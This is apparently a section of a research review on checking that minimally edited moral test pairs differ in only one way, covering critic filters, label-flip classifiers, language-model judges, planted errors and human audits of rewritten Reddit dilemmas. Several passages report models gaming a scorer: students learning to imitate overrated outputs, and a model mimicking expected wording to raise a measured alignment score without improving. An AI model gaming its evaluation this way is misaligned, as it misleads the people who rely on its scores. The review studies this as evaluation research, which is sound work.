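Filtering contexts by a critic's score can raise the average score more than it raises true quality. The score can be treated as true quality plus an error, so a filter that keeps high-scoring contexts keeps some that the critic overrates along with the good ones. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of the same width, only half of the rise in the average score comes from higher quality. Retraining can make this worse, because the student learns to imitate the overrated contexts too.

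*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a generator produces two outputs 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scoring model also rewards an irrelevant feature, which gives the third output the highest score. The score looks informative at first because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. Training the generator on the score then makes the worst output more common.

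The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Selection can do harm when the errors favour particular kinds of output. The same paper describes one such case, in which a prompt change raised the measured alignment of a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model mimicked the expected wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

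In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining, though not with moral text. In their mathematical model, filtering helps at first because it reduces noise, but over many rounds the generator converges on whatever the filter treats as correct, including its biases, so the gains level off or reverse. A stricter filter speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the end result. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. A filter trained on 60,000 real images greatly improved the generator, while weaker filters led to an early plateau or a decline.

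When outputs are filtered once, without retraining, the generator cannot adapt to the filter's mistakes. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) applied such a filter to pairs of questions and database queries. The filter raised the hand-checked accuracy of every dataset and usually kept more than half of the pairs.

### Other explanations for the gap

Selection is a tempting explanation for Rao and colleagues' results, but their own figures suggest that it accounts for only part of the gap.

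Much of the difference between the 33-point rise in the pass rate and the 15-point rise in people's ratings comes from the threshold. A context whose score rises from 0.79 to 0.81 changes from a fail to a pass, although its score has barely changed. The mean critic score, which has no threshold, rose by 19 points, much closer to the rise in people's ratings, though the two scales are only roughly comparable.

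The share of significant shifts also rose by about 23 points. People's validity ratings don't reflect this because they count slight and significant shifts equally. The critic was probably more confident about significant shifts. If so, its pass rate would rise faster than the share of valid contexts even if the students didn't exploit its errors. This would also explain why the first student's contexts passed the critic more often than GPT-3's, although people found slightly fewer of the student's contexts valid.

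The timing doesn't fit selection very well either. If each round of selection added to the inflation, the gap between the pass rate and people's validity ratings should have widened from one student to the next. But it barely changed from the first student to the final one, as the pass rate rose by 18 points and the validity ratings by 17. Almost all of the widening came with the switch from GPT-3 to the first student, and most of it appeared even in the version trained without the critic.

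The clearest evidence for selection comes from comparing the two versions of the first student, which differ only in whether the critic filtered their training data. Filtering raised the pass rate by 8 points, the mean critic score by 7 and people's validity ratings by 3. Selection would produce this pattern, but the 3-point difference in people's ratings could be due to chance, which could produce a difference of about four points even with 1,000 contexts per model.

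So the critic probably did inflate its own scores somewhat, but 33 against 15 exaggerates how much. Whatever the amount, the critic's score was a poor guide to the remaining error, so people have to label a sample of the accepted contexts, including those with the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly uses a labelled audit set to test whether the outputs that a scoring model ranks highest are better.

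### Keeping only texts whose label flips

Other filters test whether an edit changes the label a classifier gives a text. Two systems from 2022 used this method to produce training data for general language tasks.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, worked with pairs of sentences that carry one of the three entailment labels. GPT-3 rewrote one phrase in the first sentence to produce a chosen new label. Simple rules removed obvious failures, such as copies of the prompt. A classifier then calculated

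shift = *p*(new label | edited text) − *p*(new label | original text)

and the system kept edits with a large shift. Subtracting the original probability means that an edit gets no credit for a label that the classifier already favoured.

Three crowdworkers then labelled each of 510 edited pairs without seeing the originals. They gave the intended label to 83.14% of the pairs, compared with 82.55% for edits written by people, so about one in six was still wrong after filtering. The success rate ranged from 76% to 92%, depending on the original and intended labels. Each worker was paid $0.30 per ten pairs, so the check cost about $46 in wages.

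*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used one classifier for three jobs. The classifier identified the words that mattered most to its own label, and another model replaced them. The classifier then accepted only the new texts to which it assigned the target label. The researchers had no human labels for the new texts, so they also used the classifier to measure how often the label flipped, which was 68.56% of the time before filtering. After filtering, the rate would be 100% regardless of the texts' quality.

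The filtering was good enough for training. Adding the filtered texts to the training data raised a small model's average accuracy on unfamiliar and difficult tests from 60.38% to 68.38%. A model can still learn when some training labels are wrong, but each wrong label in a test set can make a good answer look bad.

Both systems replace only selected words, so the rest of the text can't change. This would help with moral pairs, although the new words can still introduce off-target changes. For example, one of AutoCAD's edits turns an old woman holding shopping bags into a blond woman who is chatting.

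### Which model should judge the flip

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, found that classifiers trained for the task were often the worst choice for judging whether a label had flipped. They had five models rewrite news articles, film reviews and sentence pairs, and used 15 models to judge the results. They also recruited 90 native English speakers to label samples of 45 rewrites. Agreement between the participants was moderate (kappa = 0.55).

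The researchers grouped the judges by their relationship to the model that wrote the text and counted how often each group came closest to the participants' flip rate and how often it was furthest away. Judges from a different model family, with no extra training on the dataset, came closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest away. For independent classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset, the ratio was 0.54, although these classifiers were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. DISCO and AutoCAD both relied on fine-tuned classifiers.

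Judged against participants' ratings, a fine-tuned BERT classifier was too strict on one task and too lenient on another. In one set of rewritten news articles, participants saw a new topic in 80%, but BERT detected one in only 31%. Used as a filter, it would have discarded at least 61% of the successful rewrites. In film reviews rewritten by the same model, participants saw a flip in 62% and BERT detected one in 87%, so at least 28% of the reviews BERT accepted were failures by the participants' standard.

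Even the best judges differed from the participants by an average of 22.78 percentage points. But the participants are an imperfect standard, because they saw a flip in every rewritten sentence pair, whichever model wrote it, and the researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. The study also compares overall rates, so a judge could match the participants' rate while accepting the wrong rewrites.

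### When the label is a moral verdict

The label on a film review describes the feature that the edit is meant to change, but the corresponding label in a moral test would be the verdict, which the test is supposed to measure.

The first model in the ladder example responds to the neighbour's need but not to consent. It gives the same verdict on the base case and Rewrite A, so a filter that uses its verdicts discards this valid pair, which would have shown that the model doesn't respond to consent. The filter keeps the invalid pair, the base case and Rewrite B, because the model's verdict changes.

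Using a different model as the filter reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the two models tend to fail on the same pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 valid change pairs on which the verdict should flip. The tested model flips on 700, the filter model flips on 700, and both flip on 600. The filter keeps only the 700 pairs on which its own verdict flips, which removes 200 of the 300 pairs on which the tested model failed. The tested model then appears to flip on 600 of 700 pairs, or 86%, when the true figure is 70%.

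For invariance pairs, the equivalent filter keeps only pairs on which the verdict stays the same, so it removes the evidence of instability.

A filter that keeps only cases where the verdict flipped also changes the mix of cases in the test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flipped in 54.0% of cases where a model had first blamed nobody, but in only 8.9% of those where it had blamed the other person. If a collection contained equal numbers of each, 86% of the cases that passed the filter would be ones where the model had first blamed nobody.

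Requiring verdicts to flip in the expected direction would remove some of the most interesting results. In one dilemma, van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the narrator's closing question about whether they were in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." They expected the models to side with the narrator, but three of the four switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

Rao and colleagues' critic has a milder version of the same problem. It accepts a context when it predicts that most raters would see the intended moral effect, so contexts that divide people are less likely to reach the 0.96 threshold. A test based on the released data would probably contain too few disputed cases.

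A critic can avoid the circularity if its training labels describe the target feature instead of the verdict. For the ladder story, raters would mark whether Dana asked before borrowing the ladder and, separately, whether anything else about the neighbour had changed. They can answer both questions without deciding whether Dana did anything wrong.

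## Language models as judges of what changed

Training a critic takes thousands of human ratings, while a judge model needs only a prompt. The researcher shows a general language model the base case and the rewrite, asks what changed, and keeps or discards the pair depending on the answer. The result depends on the wording of the question and the choice of model. Most of the evidence on this method comes from general text, such as company speeches, product reviews and explanatory prose, rather than from moral cases.

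### Ways to put the question

The simplest design uses one question about the pair as a whole. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to rewrite executives' speeches to financial analysts so that they sounded, for example, more confident or more cautious, with all the figures unchanged. Matera then gave both versions to another instance of the same model and asked whether the rewrite kept the numbers and structure while clearly changing the tone, with "yes", "not sure" and "no" as the possible answers.

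That single answer has to cover several conditions, and facts can change even when the numbers and structure don't. In one of Matera's examples, the executives think a new product "will perform well", but in the more confident version it is "already exceeding expectations". A judge could correctly answer "yes" to the question, although the rewrite reports as fact a success that the executives only expected in the original. The handling of doubtful cases also matters. Matera's main text describes discarding everything short of a clear "yes", but the appendix describes discarding only the "no" answers.

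A more informative design has the judge list every difference between the two texts and then rate how much each one could matter to the verdict. For the ladder story, a faultless judge would return something like this:

| Rewrite | Difference from the base case | Could it affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dana asks before borrowing the ladder | Yes, but this is the target feature |
| B | Dana asks before borrowing the ladder | Yes, but this is the target feature |
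| B | The neighbour is elderly | Possibly |
| B | The neighbour needs the ladder that day | Yes |

Rewrite A passes, and Rewrite B fails because of the last two rows. The list also shows the researcher what to repair, and a human reviewer can check it against the texts in a few seconds.

Listing the differences takes only close reading, but rating them requires a view about what matters morally. A judge that gave no weight to the neighbour's need could list it correctly and still pass the pair. Researchers can avoid this by using only the list and rejecting any pair with an entry that is neither the target feature nor a harmless change they agreed on beforehand, such as "a" becoming "an".

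A judge can also read one text at a time and score it on fixed features, and a program can then compare the scores. For the ladder story, the features might be whether Dana asked, how long the loan lasted and how badly the neighbour needed the ladder. The judge never sees the other version, so it can't dismiss a difference as minor. Matera also describes scoring both versions of a speech for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, although the prompt in the appendix contains only the three-way question. Like an entailment check, separate scoring misses any feature that nobody put on the list. The scores can also differ by chance. For instance, the judge has to guess how badly the neighbour needed the ladder in the base case, which doesn't mention it.

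### Panels of judges

A panel puts the same questions to several models and combines their answers. The rule for combining them matters a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 200 of 1,000 pairs are invalid, and each judge catches 80% of the invalid pairs and keeps 90% of the valid ones.

| Panel | Invalid pairs left | Valid pairs left | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 720 | 5% |
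| Two judges with unrelated mistakes, both must accept | 8 | 648 | 1% |
| Two judges with unrelated mistakes, one acceptance is enough | 72 | 792 | 8% |
| Two judges that miss the same invalid pairs, both must accept | 40 | 648 | 6% |

In the last row, the second judge catches no flawed pairs that the first missed, and it wrongly flags some valid pairs that the first accepted, so adding it makes the results slightly worse. A panel helps only if its judges miss different flawed pairs.

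Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several, because it shows only whether that model is consistent. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judge models score chatbots' conversations with another model that played a person in emotional distress. They estimated the noise between runs of one judge at 0.095 and between different judges at 1.439, about 15 times as much.

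More concrete questions can reduce the disagreement. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the scoring instructions so that judges had to count something, the spread between strong judges fell by 85%, but it barely changed for a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. For a moral pair, this suggests asking whether the rewrite adds any fact about the neighbour instead of whether the story is essentially the same.

Before using the scenarios in those conversations, Huang and colleagues also filtered them with two judge models. The filter rejects a scenario if it steers the chatbot towards particular advice, contains errors or implausible details, or duplicates another scenario. They used two judges so that fewer good scenarios would be rejected by mistake. In their description of the filter, they don't report how often the judges agreed, but they promise to release that figure with the scenarios on publication.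 The filter also assesses each scenario by itself, so it can't check whether two versions differ in only one way.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, needed to edit texts so that one attribute changed, such as a reviewer's opinion of the food, while another stayed the same, such as the opinion of the service. Two language models, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, judged each pair of original and edited texts, and Klein kept a pair only if both accepted it. The two texts appeared in random order, with no indication of which was edited or which attribute should have changed. The judges assessed whether each attribute was the same in both texts, rated the fluency of each text and flagged any other change in meaning.

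| Texts | What the edit should change | Pairs judged | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Product reviews | Use of negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Product reviews | References to the writer ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

The gender edits were easy to get right, because the writing model swapped only names, pronouns and gendered nouns. It is more surprising that the judges rejected 59% of the restaurant review edits, since people wrote those edits and human labels already showed that the opinion of the service had stayed the same. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the judges found real faults that the labels don't record, such as clumsy wording, or were too strict.

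A word list did better than the judges at detecting whether a negation or a first-person word had appeared or disappeared. Klein used it because, in a pilot, the judges had missed real changes in the product reviews. Two models that read the accepted negation edits still rated 12% to 22% of them as broken, or as having changed a fact, the opinion or its strength. The judges agreed only poorly to moderately with each other.

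### CHIVE's filters

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and tries to explain it by editing the prompt. The paper includes counts for each stage of filtering. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code returns. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

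The prompts are general rather than moral. Most come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and two further runs use transcripts from PETRI, a tool that tests models in simulated scenarios. But they raise the same problem as moral pairs, because an edit explains a behaviour only if nothing else changed with it.

The pipeline works as follows:

1. The tested model answers each prompt 30 times.
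2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers to each version and proposes a cause.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support that cause. The pipeline averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8 out of 10.
5. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses up to four edits from each investigation, two that say most about the cause and two that rule out other explanations.
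6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the original prompt with each edited one and describes the difference. It doesn't know how the edit affected the tested model, so its description can't give the result away. It also flags edits that changed several things at once.

Each edit then becomes a claim that this change would alter how often the behaviour occurs, and the claims pass through three filters. The concreteness filter uses a judge model to score the proposed cause from 1 (a vague association) to 4 (a definite mechanism) and keeps claims that score 3 or more. At the same stage, the researchers balance true and false claims and cap the total at 2,000. The reproducibility filter has another agent remake the edit from its description and keeps the claim if the result recurs. The single-change filter drops the edits that Sonnet flagged.

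| Stage | Gemma 3 27B, user prompts | Qwen3 8B, user prompts | Qwen3.5 397B, user prompts | Qwen3 8B, PETRI | Qwen3.5 397B, PETRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,408 | 1,320 | 1,268 | 625 | 409 |
| Claims | 4,433 | 4,041 | 3,972 | 2,125 | 1,322 |
| After concreteness filter and balancing | 1,637 | 1,870 | 1,309 | 1,442 | 708 |
| After reproducibility filter | 1,433 | 1,666 | 1,173 | 1,277 | 630 |
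| After single-change filter | 1,294 | 1,497 | 1,076 | 1,196 | 580 |

The largest drop comes at the concreteness stage, but it does not measure quality because balancing and the cap also remove sound claims. The reproducibility and single-change filters each keep about 90% of the claims that reach them. In the Gemma run, the single-change filter cut 1,433 claims to 1,294, discarding 10%. Across the five runs, it discarded between 6% and 10%.

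Making the edit a second time, from the judge's description, is the most original part of the design, and it can catch changes the judge missed. Suppose a tested model changes its verdict on Rewrite B because of the neighbour's need, but the judge describes the edit only as "Dana asks first". An agent working from that description would write something like Rewrite A. The tested model would no longer change its verdict, and the pipeline would drop the claim.

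This check doesn't work when every natural way of making the edit also causes the off-target change. Any agent that rewrites Fränken and colleagues' park story so that the architect fails to act will probably add someone else who does the work. The check also drops edits whose effect depends on small differences in wording. That suits CHIVE, but moral tests often use invariance pairs to find this kind of instability.

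Karvonen and colleagues don't describe comparing the single-change filter with human reviewers, so the 90% retention rate could mean that most edits were clean or that the judge missed many faulty ones. Their conclusions also hold without the filters, which is reassuring for their study but doesn't measure the filters' accuracy. They released the unfiltered claims and the filter code, so other researchers could measure it by having people label a sample.

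An investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Opus: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. A full run on the user prompts costs about $3,300, or roughly $2.20 to $3.10 for each claim that survives all three filters. These figures exclude the computing costs of the tested model, and the breakdown lists no cost for the filters. Verification is expensive because the judge processes a prompt of about 42,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) five times. Karvonen and colleagues think once is probably enough, which would reduce the cost of an investigation to about $1.30.

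Checking a short moral pair should cost far less. At the Opus prices they used, a call with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs less than two cents, so one judge could check 1,000 pairs for under $20.

### Judges related to the writer

In CHIVE, one Claude model writes the edits and another decides whether they changed more than one thing. Matera used the same model for both jobs and considered this an advantage, because the writer and the judge would interpret the text in the same way. That shared interpretation is a reason to choose a different judge if the aim is to catch the writer's mistakes.

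A judge model may show self-preference, a tendency to favour text that resembles its own output. Huang and colleagues list a preference for the judge's own model family among the known biases of judge models, along with biases related to answer length and position. A judge with self-preference might pass a faulty rewrite because the style resembles its own.

A judge can also miss errors because it tends to make the same ones itself, even if it has no preference for its own style. If GPT-4 had judged the stories it wrote for Fränken and colleagues, it would probably have approved many of the ones where it had confused a means with a side effect. Adding more judges from the same model family wouldn't help much, and their agreement could make the result look more reliable than it was.

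Liga and colleagues used language models to label material similar to moral pairs. Before writing the phrases that five annotators rated, they added 262 control pairs to an earlier collection. Of these, 189 involved non-moral norms such as etiquette and 73 were purely descriptive. The labels came from three related models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. An author then reviewed the flagged items and a sample of 30 pairs.

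This procedure checked whether each pair belonged in its category but not whether the pair contained unintended changes. A simple count later revealed a problem with the pairs.

| Set | Pairs | Average size of edit, in tokens | Pairs with different opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 73 | 4.2 | 1% |
| Other norms, original | 32 | 5.5 | 31% |
| Other norms, added | 189 | 7.7 | 81% |

Most of the added pairs contrasted whole sentences, while the moral pairs differed by a phrase. Larger edits tend to cause larger changes inside a model, so comparisons between the two sets partly reflected edit size. Correct labels did not reveal this problem, which was found with a count and no judge. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs that differed by one to three tokens, with edits of similar size and position in every category.

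The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, as *Truth or Twist?* also suggested. Klein used gpt-oss-120b both to write most of the edits and as one of the two judges, so only the Qwen judge was independent of the writer. Klein checked the judges against human labels, but those labels exist only for the restaurant reviews, where people wrote the edits, so they can't show whether gpt-oss-120b judged its own edits too leniently.

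In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), one model edits a scientific sentence and a model from another family answers narrow questions about the edit, including whether the facts are identical, whether the style is comparable and which part of the claim changed. A pair passes only if the checking model names the part that the researchers asked to have changed. Human annotators decide in which direction the edit should move a score. The researchers point out that if a model decided this, the test would measure only whether two models agree. The same division of labour would suit moral pairs, where models could check the facts and people could decide whether a verdict ought to change.

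Blinding withholds information that could bias the judge. A judge told which feature should have changed may look only for that feature, and one told the tested model's verdict may describe the edit in a way that explains that verdict. Klein hid the intended change, and Karvonen and colleagues hid the outcome. Researchers can also hide which model wrote the text, although the judge might still identify the model from its style. Blinding doesn't help when the judge would miss the neighbour's need anyway.

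### Planting known errors

Researchers can measure how much a judge misses by inserting known changes and counting how many it catches. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, did this with 80 passages of general prose. Each edit strengthened a claim, for example by changing "some streams" to "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

Kaliutau tested each edit in three ways. In the bare version, only the planted words changed. In the reworded version, Gemma 4 31B also rephrased the rest of the passage but kept the edited sentence word for word. The third test used the same reworded passages and gave the judge a short checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes. The judges decided whether each passage preserved the original's meaning. Every edit changed the meaning, so they should have rejected every passage.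 The table shows how often they wrongly approved one.

| Judge | Bare edit | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Every judge missed far more changes when the surrounding text had also changed. In one passage, "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "we always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit when it was the only change but approved it when the rest of the passage was also reworded, although its explanation mentioned a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". It had found the difference but misjudged its importance, and the difference-listing design can fail on a moral pair in this way. With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the reworded passage.

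The results give little support to self-preference. Gemma wrote the reworded passages and approved more of them than any other judge, but DeepSeek approved almost as many. Gemma was also by far the most lenient judge of the bare edits, which it had not reworded. From the bare edits to the reworded passages, Gemma's approval rate rose by about 35 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 60. Gemma seems to be lenient in general, though its higher starting rate left less room for an increase.

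The checklist looks very effective, but the test couldn't measure how many good rewrites it would reject. The only acceptable passages had an added heading and no other change, which makes them much easier to approve than a full paraphrase. Even so, GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77. In a review of 24 reworded passages, 20 showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted error, so part of the rise in false approvals may come from extra changes distracting from the planted one. All four judges are small or inexpensive models, and a frontier model might well do better.

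*C2-Faith* (2026) is only partly comparable because its judges look for planted errors in the steps of a model's reasoning. They caught 91.3% of errors that involved a minor rewrite of the step and 81.1% of those that involved a moderate rewrite. The second figure comes from only 37 cases, so chance could explain the gap, but the gap is in the same direction as in Kaliutau's results. The judges caught more of the errors that swapped a single number or sign (93% to 95%).

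For moral pairs, this suggests that judges are most useful when the rewrite is a small edit, such as changing "without asking" to "after asking". They probably do worse on Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings from another point of view, where nearly every sentence changes.

The effect on a finished test could be large. Suppose that 20% of the pairs are invalid and that a judge keeps 90% of the valid ones. If it missed 16% of the invalid pairs, as DeepSeek did with bare edits, about 4% of the pairs it kept would be invalid. If it missed 78%, as DeepSeek did with reworded passages, that share would be about 18%, close to the 20% without a filter.

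A researcher can run the same kind of test on moral pairs by taking rewrites that people have confirmed as valid and adding one off-target change to half of them. In the ladder story, the neighbour might become elderly, the ladder might come back a week late, or Dana might have an urgent reason to borrow it. The share of planted changes that the judge catches estimates its sensitivity, and the share of untouched rewrites that it accepts estimates its specificity. A judge that rejects everything can't score well on both. Because rewording made such a difference in Kaliutau's test, some of the planted changes should be in fully reworded stories.

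These estimates cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An elderly neighbour is easy to think of, but few people would think to plant a city mandate that makes a renovation look officially approved, as in Fränken and colleagues' park story.

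## Review by experts and crowdworkers

A person who reads both the original and the rewrite can notice a change that nobody thought to plant or to put on a checklist. Most projects therefore rely on human readers at some point, and researchers grade classifiers and judge models against human answers. But two people who read the same pair often notice different things. An audit of rewritten Reddit dilemmas reports mainly that 94% of the rewrites passed, but it also shows how much readers can differ.

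### Eleven ways to rewrite a dilemma

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected posts from January to March 2025 and dropped any under 1,000 characters. Gemini produced eleven versions of each remaining post, about 32,000 rewrites in total. Instructions in the prompt set the limits on each rewrite.

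| Rewrite | What the model should do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | Delete one piece of background | About 10% of the text |
| Change a trivial detail | Alter the weather, time of day or similar | 10% of the text; same relationships, intentions and outcomes |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | Insert neutral trivia | 20 tokens; total length grows by less than 15% |
| Change the point of view (two versions) | Retell the post in the first person without forum slang, or in the third person | Same activities, settings and relationships; similar length |
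| Add a persuasive sentence (six versions) | Have the narrator express guilt or innocence, report what friends think, or describe a pattern in somebody's behaviour | Same events, actions and outcomes |

The six persuasion prompts also include an instruction to remove or replace any statement in the post that contradicts the new sentence. The model may therefore delete part of the original post as well as add a sentence.

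### A hundred rewrites and two reviewers

Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and answered five yes-or-no questions about each one.

| Question | Reviewer 1 "yes" | Reviewer 2 "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the core conflict preserved? | 100 | 100 | 100% | Undefined |
| Did the target feature change? | 100 | 98 | 98% | 0.00 |
| Are there unintended changes? | 19 | 8 | 75% | −0.04 |
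| Is the text coherent? | 99 | 95 | 96% | 0.32 |
| Does the rewrite pass overall? | 99 | 95 | 94% | −0.02 |

The sample is about 0.3% of the rewrites. If the researchers spread it evenly across the kinds of rewrite, it includes about nine of each, too few to say much about any one kind.

The 94% comes from the last row. Reviewer 1 rejected one rewrite and Reviewer 2 rejected five others, so both accepted 94. The row on unintended changes matters most for validity, and its results look much worse. The reviewers raised 27 flags between them and disagreed about 25 rewrites. Each disagreement accounts for one flag, so the other two flags must belong to a single rewrite that both reviewers flagged.

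| | Reviewer 2 flagged it | Reviewer 2 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 flagged it | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Reviewer 1 did not | 7 | 74 | 81 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

If both had placed their flags at random, they would have shared about 1.5 rewrites (19% of 8). The expected agreement, counting both shared flags and shared silence, is

*p*ₑ = 0.19 × 0.08 + 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.760

and so

κ = (0.75 − 0.760) / (1 − 0.760) = −0.04

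The raw counts, like kappa, show that a flag from one reviewer did not make a flag from the other more likely. Reviewer 1 flagged one of the eight rewrites that Reviewer 2 flagged (13%) and 18 of the other 92 (20%).

### Whether kappa is to blame

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low values to kappa's known weakness when almost every answer is the same. They are right about most of the table, where Reviewer 1 said that the target feature had changed in all 100 rewrites. Kappa is then zero whatever Reviewer 2 answered, unless Reviewer 2 also said so for all 100, in which case it is undefined. The last two rows show how erratic kappa becomes. Each reviewer's total is the same in both rows, but kappa is 0.32 in one, because Reviewer 1's single objection coincided with one of Reviewer 2's, and −0.02 in the other, because it did not.

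The defence is much weaker for unintended changes. Agreement was only 75%, slightly below what chance would produce. Kappa could also have been well above zero despite the lopsided totals. If all eight of Reviewer 2's flags had fallen on rewrites that Reviewer 1 also flagged, agreement would have been 89% and kappa 0.54. These figures give no evidence that the reviewers were detecting the same problem, although with so few flags, reviewers whose judgements overlap a little could still share only one by chance.

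So the audit doesn't establish how many rewrites contain an unintended change. The rate could be 1% if only the shared flag was right, 26% if every flag was, or higher if both reviewers missed some changes. Agreement was better on another task in the same study, where two raters read 100 of the models' reasoning traces and marked whether the model had rechecked its conclusion. They agreed on 94.9%, with a kappa of 0.90. Checking for unintended changes is harder because the rater has to find a change and then decide whether it counts.

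### Flagged changes that passed

One or both reviewers flagged an unintended change in 26 rewrites, but only six were rejected overall by either reviewer. Both reviewers therefore accepted at least 20 of the flagged rewrites. According to the paper, 94% "passed all checks", but at most 74% could have had no problem marked by either reviewer on any question.

The reviewers evidently excused changes they considered minor when they answered the overall question. This can be reasonable, since an unintended change makes a pair invalid only if it could affect the moral verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say the disagreements were over minor problems, such as shifts in tone, awkwardly placed sentences and details that didn't fit the context. But it is odd to excuse shifts in tone here, because six of the eleven rewrites are meant to test whether the narrator's tone and framing affect the verdict.

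The paper prints one example of each kind of rewrite. The researchers chose cases in which at least three of the four tested models changed their verdict, so the examples aren't typical, but several contain edits that a strict reviewer would reject.

| Intended change | What the rewrite did | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator claims innocence | Deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added that the reaction was justified | The narrator no longer expresses remorse |
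| Narrator expresses guilt | Replaced "but am I just being a bratty, selfish little sister?" with "I feel like I messed up here" | A harsher self-criticism disappears |
| Other party has a bad pattern | Added that a mother-in-law always expects others to pay "for her luxuries" | Her car expenses become luxuries |
| Remove unimportant background | Deleted the narrator's age, sex, height and weight from a discussion of body image | Facts that may be central to the dispute disappear |

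The rewrite that deleted the narrator's remorse is the clearest case. A model that blames the narrator more after this rewrite may be reacting to the new claim of innocence or to the missing apology, and comparing the two versions can't show which. Gemini did follow its prompt, though, since remorse contradicts a claim of innocence. A reviewer checking that the rewrite followed its instructions would pass it, but one checking that only one thing changed would reject it, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree if nobody had told them which standard to use.

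A better design would use three texts: the original, one with the remorse deleted, and one with the remorse deleted and the claim of innocence added. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the claim.

### Posts retold by the other side

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) uses posts from the same forum to measure social sycophancy, a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image. One part of the benchmark takes posts whose narrators the forum judged not to be in the wrong and pairs each with a GPT-4o retelling from the other person's side. A consistent model should clear the original narrator and blame the new one. A pair counts as sycophantic if the model clears both, which the 11 tested models did in 48% of cases on average.

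GPT-4o also did the filtering. It first judged whether the other person in the post was clearly in the wrong, and during the rewriting it could return "N/A" if a retelling made no sense. Of 2,000 posts, 1,591 ended up in pairs and 20% were discarded. Three expert annotators labelled 450 model responses to check the automatic scoring of traits such as emotional validation. After a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements, they reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of at least 0.70 on every trait. Cheng and colleagues mention no human review of the retellings when they describe how they built them.

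Their printed examples suggest that such a review would have found problems. In one original post, the narrator asks whether it was wrong not to give a niece money for her graduation. The retold version asks whether the niece is wrong to feel "disappointed and undervalued" after three weeks at her aunt's house. A sensible reader could decide that neither is wrong, because an aunt doesn't owe her niece money and a niece can't be blamed much for a feeling, but the benchmark would count those judgments as sycophantic.

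The rewriting prompt also has a problem. It instructs GPT-4o to turn the forum's usual question into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" That question is about the original narrator, so a consistent model should clear the same person both times, and the benchmark would again count this as sycophancy. In the printed retellings that include a question, the new narrator asks about their own conduct, so GPT-4o apparently often departed from the instruction. Someone would have to read the posts to find out how often.

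In a five-week project in January 2026, Wang audited the retold posts for a different fault and found that 52% had lost important details (*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*). Restricting the test to faithful retellings lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

One of Cheng and colleagues' examples shows how losing a detail can have this effect. In the original, a mother-in-law screams at the narrator's wife until the wife takes a crying baby out of his car seat on the highway. The mother-in-law's version opens with a son-in-law who wouldn't calm the baby and got angry at her daughter for trying. That opening doesn't mention taking the baby out of the car seat, the most dangerous part of the story, so a model that sides with her based on that opening may simply be judging a milder case.

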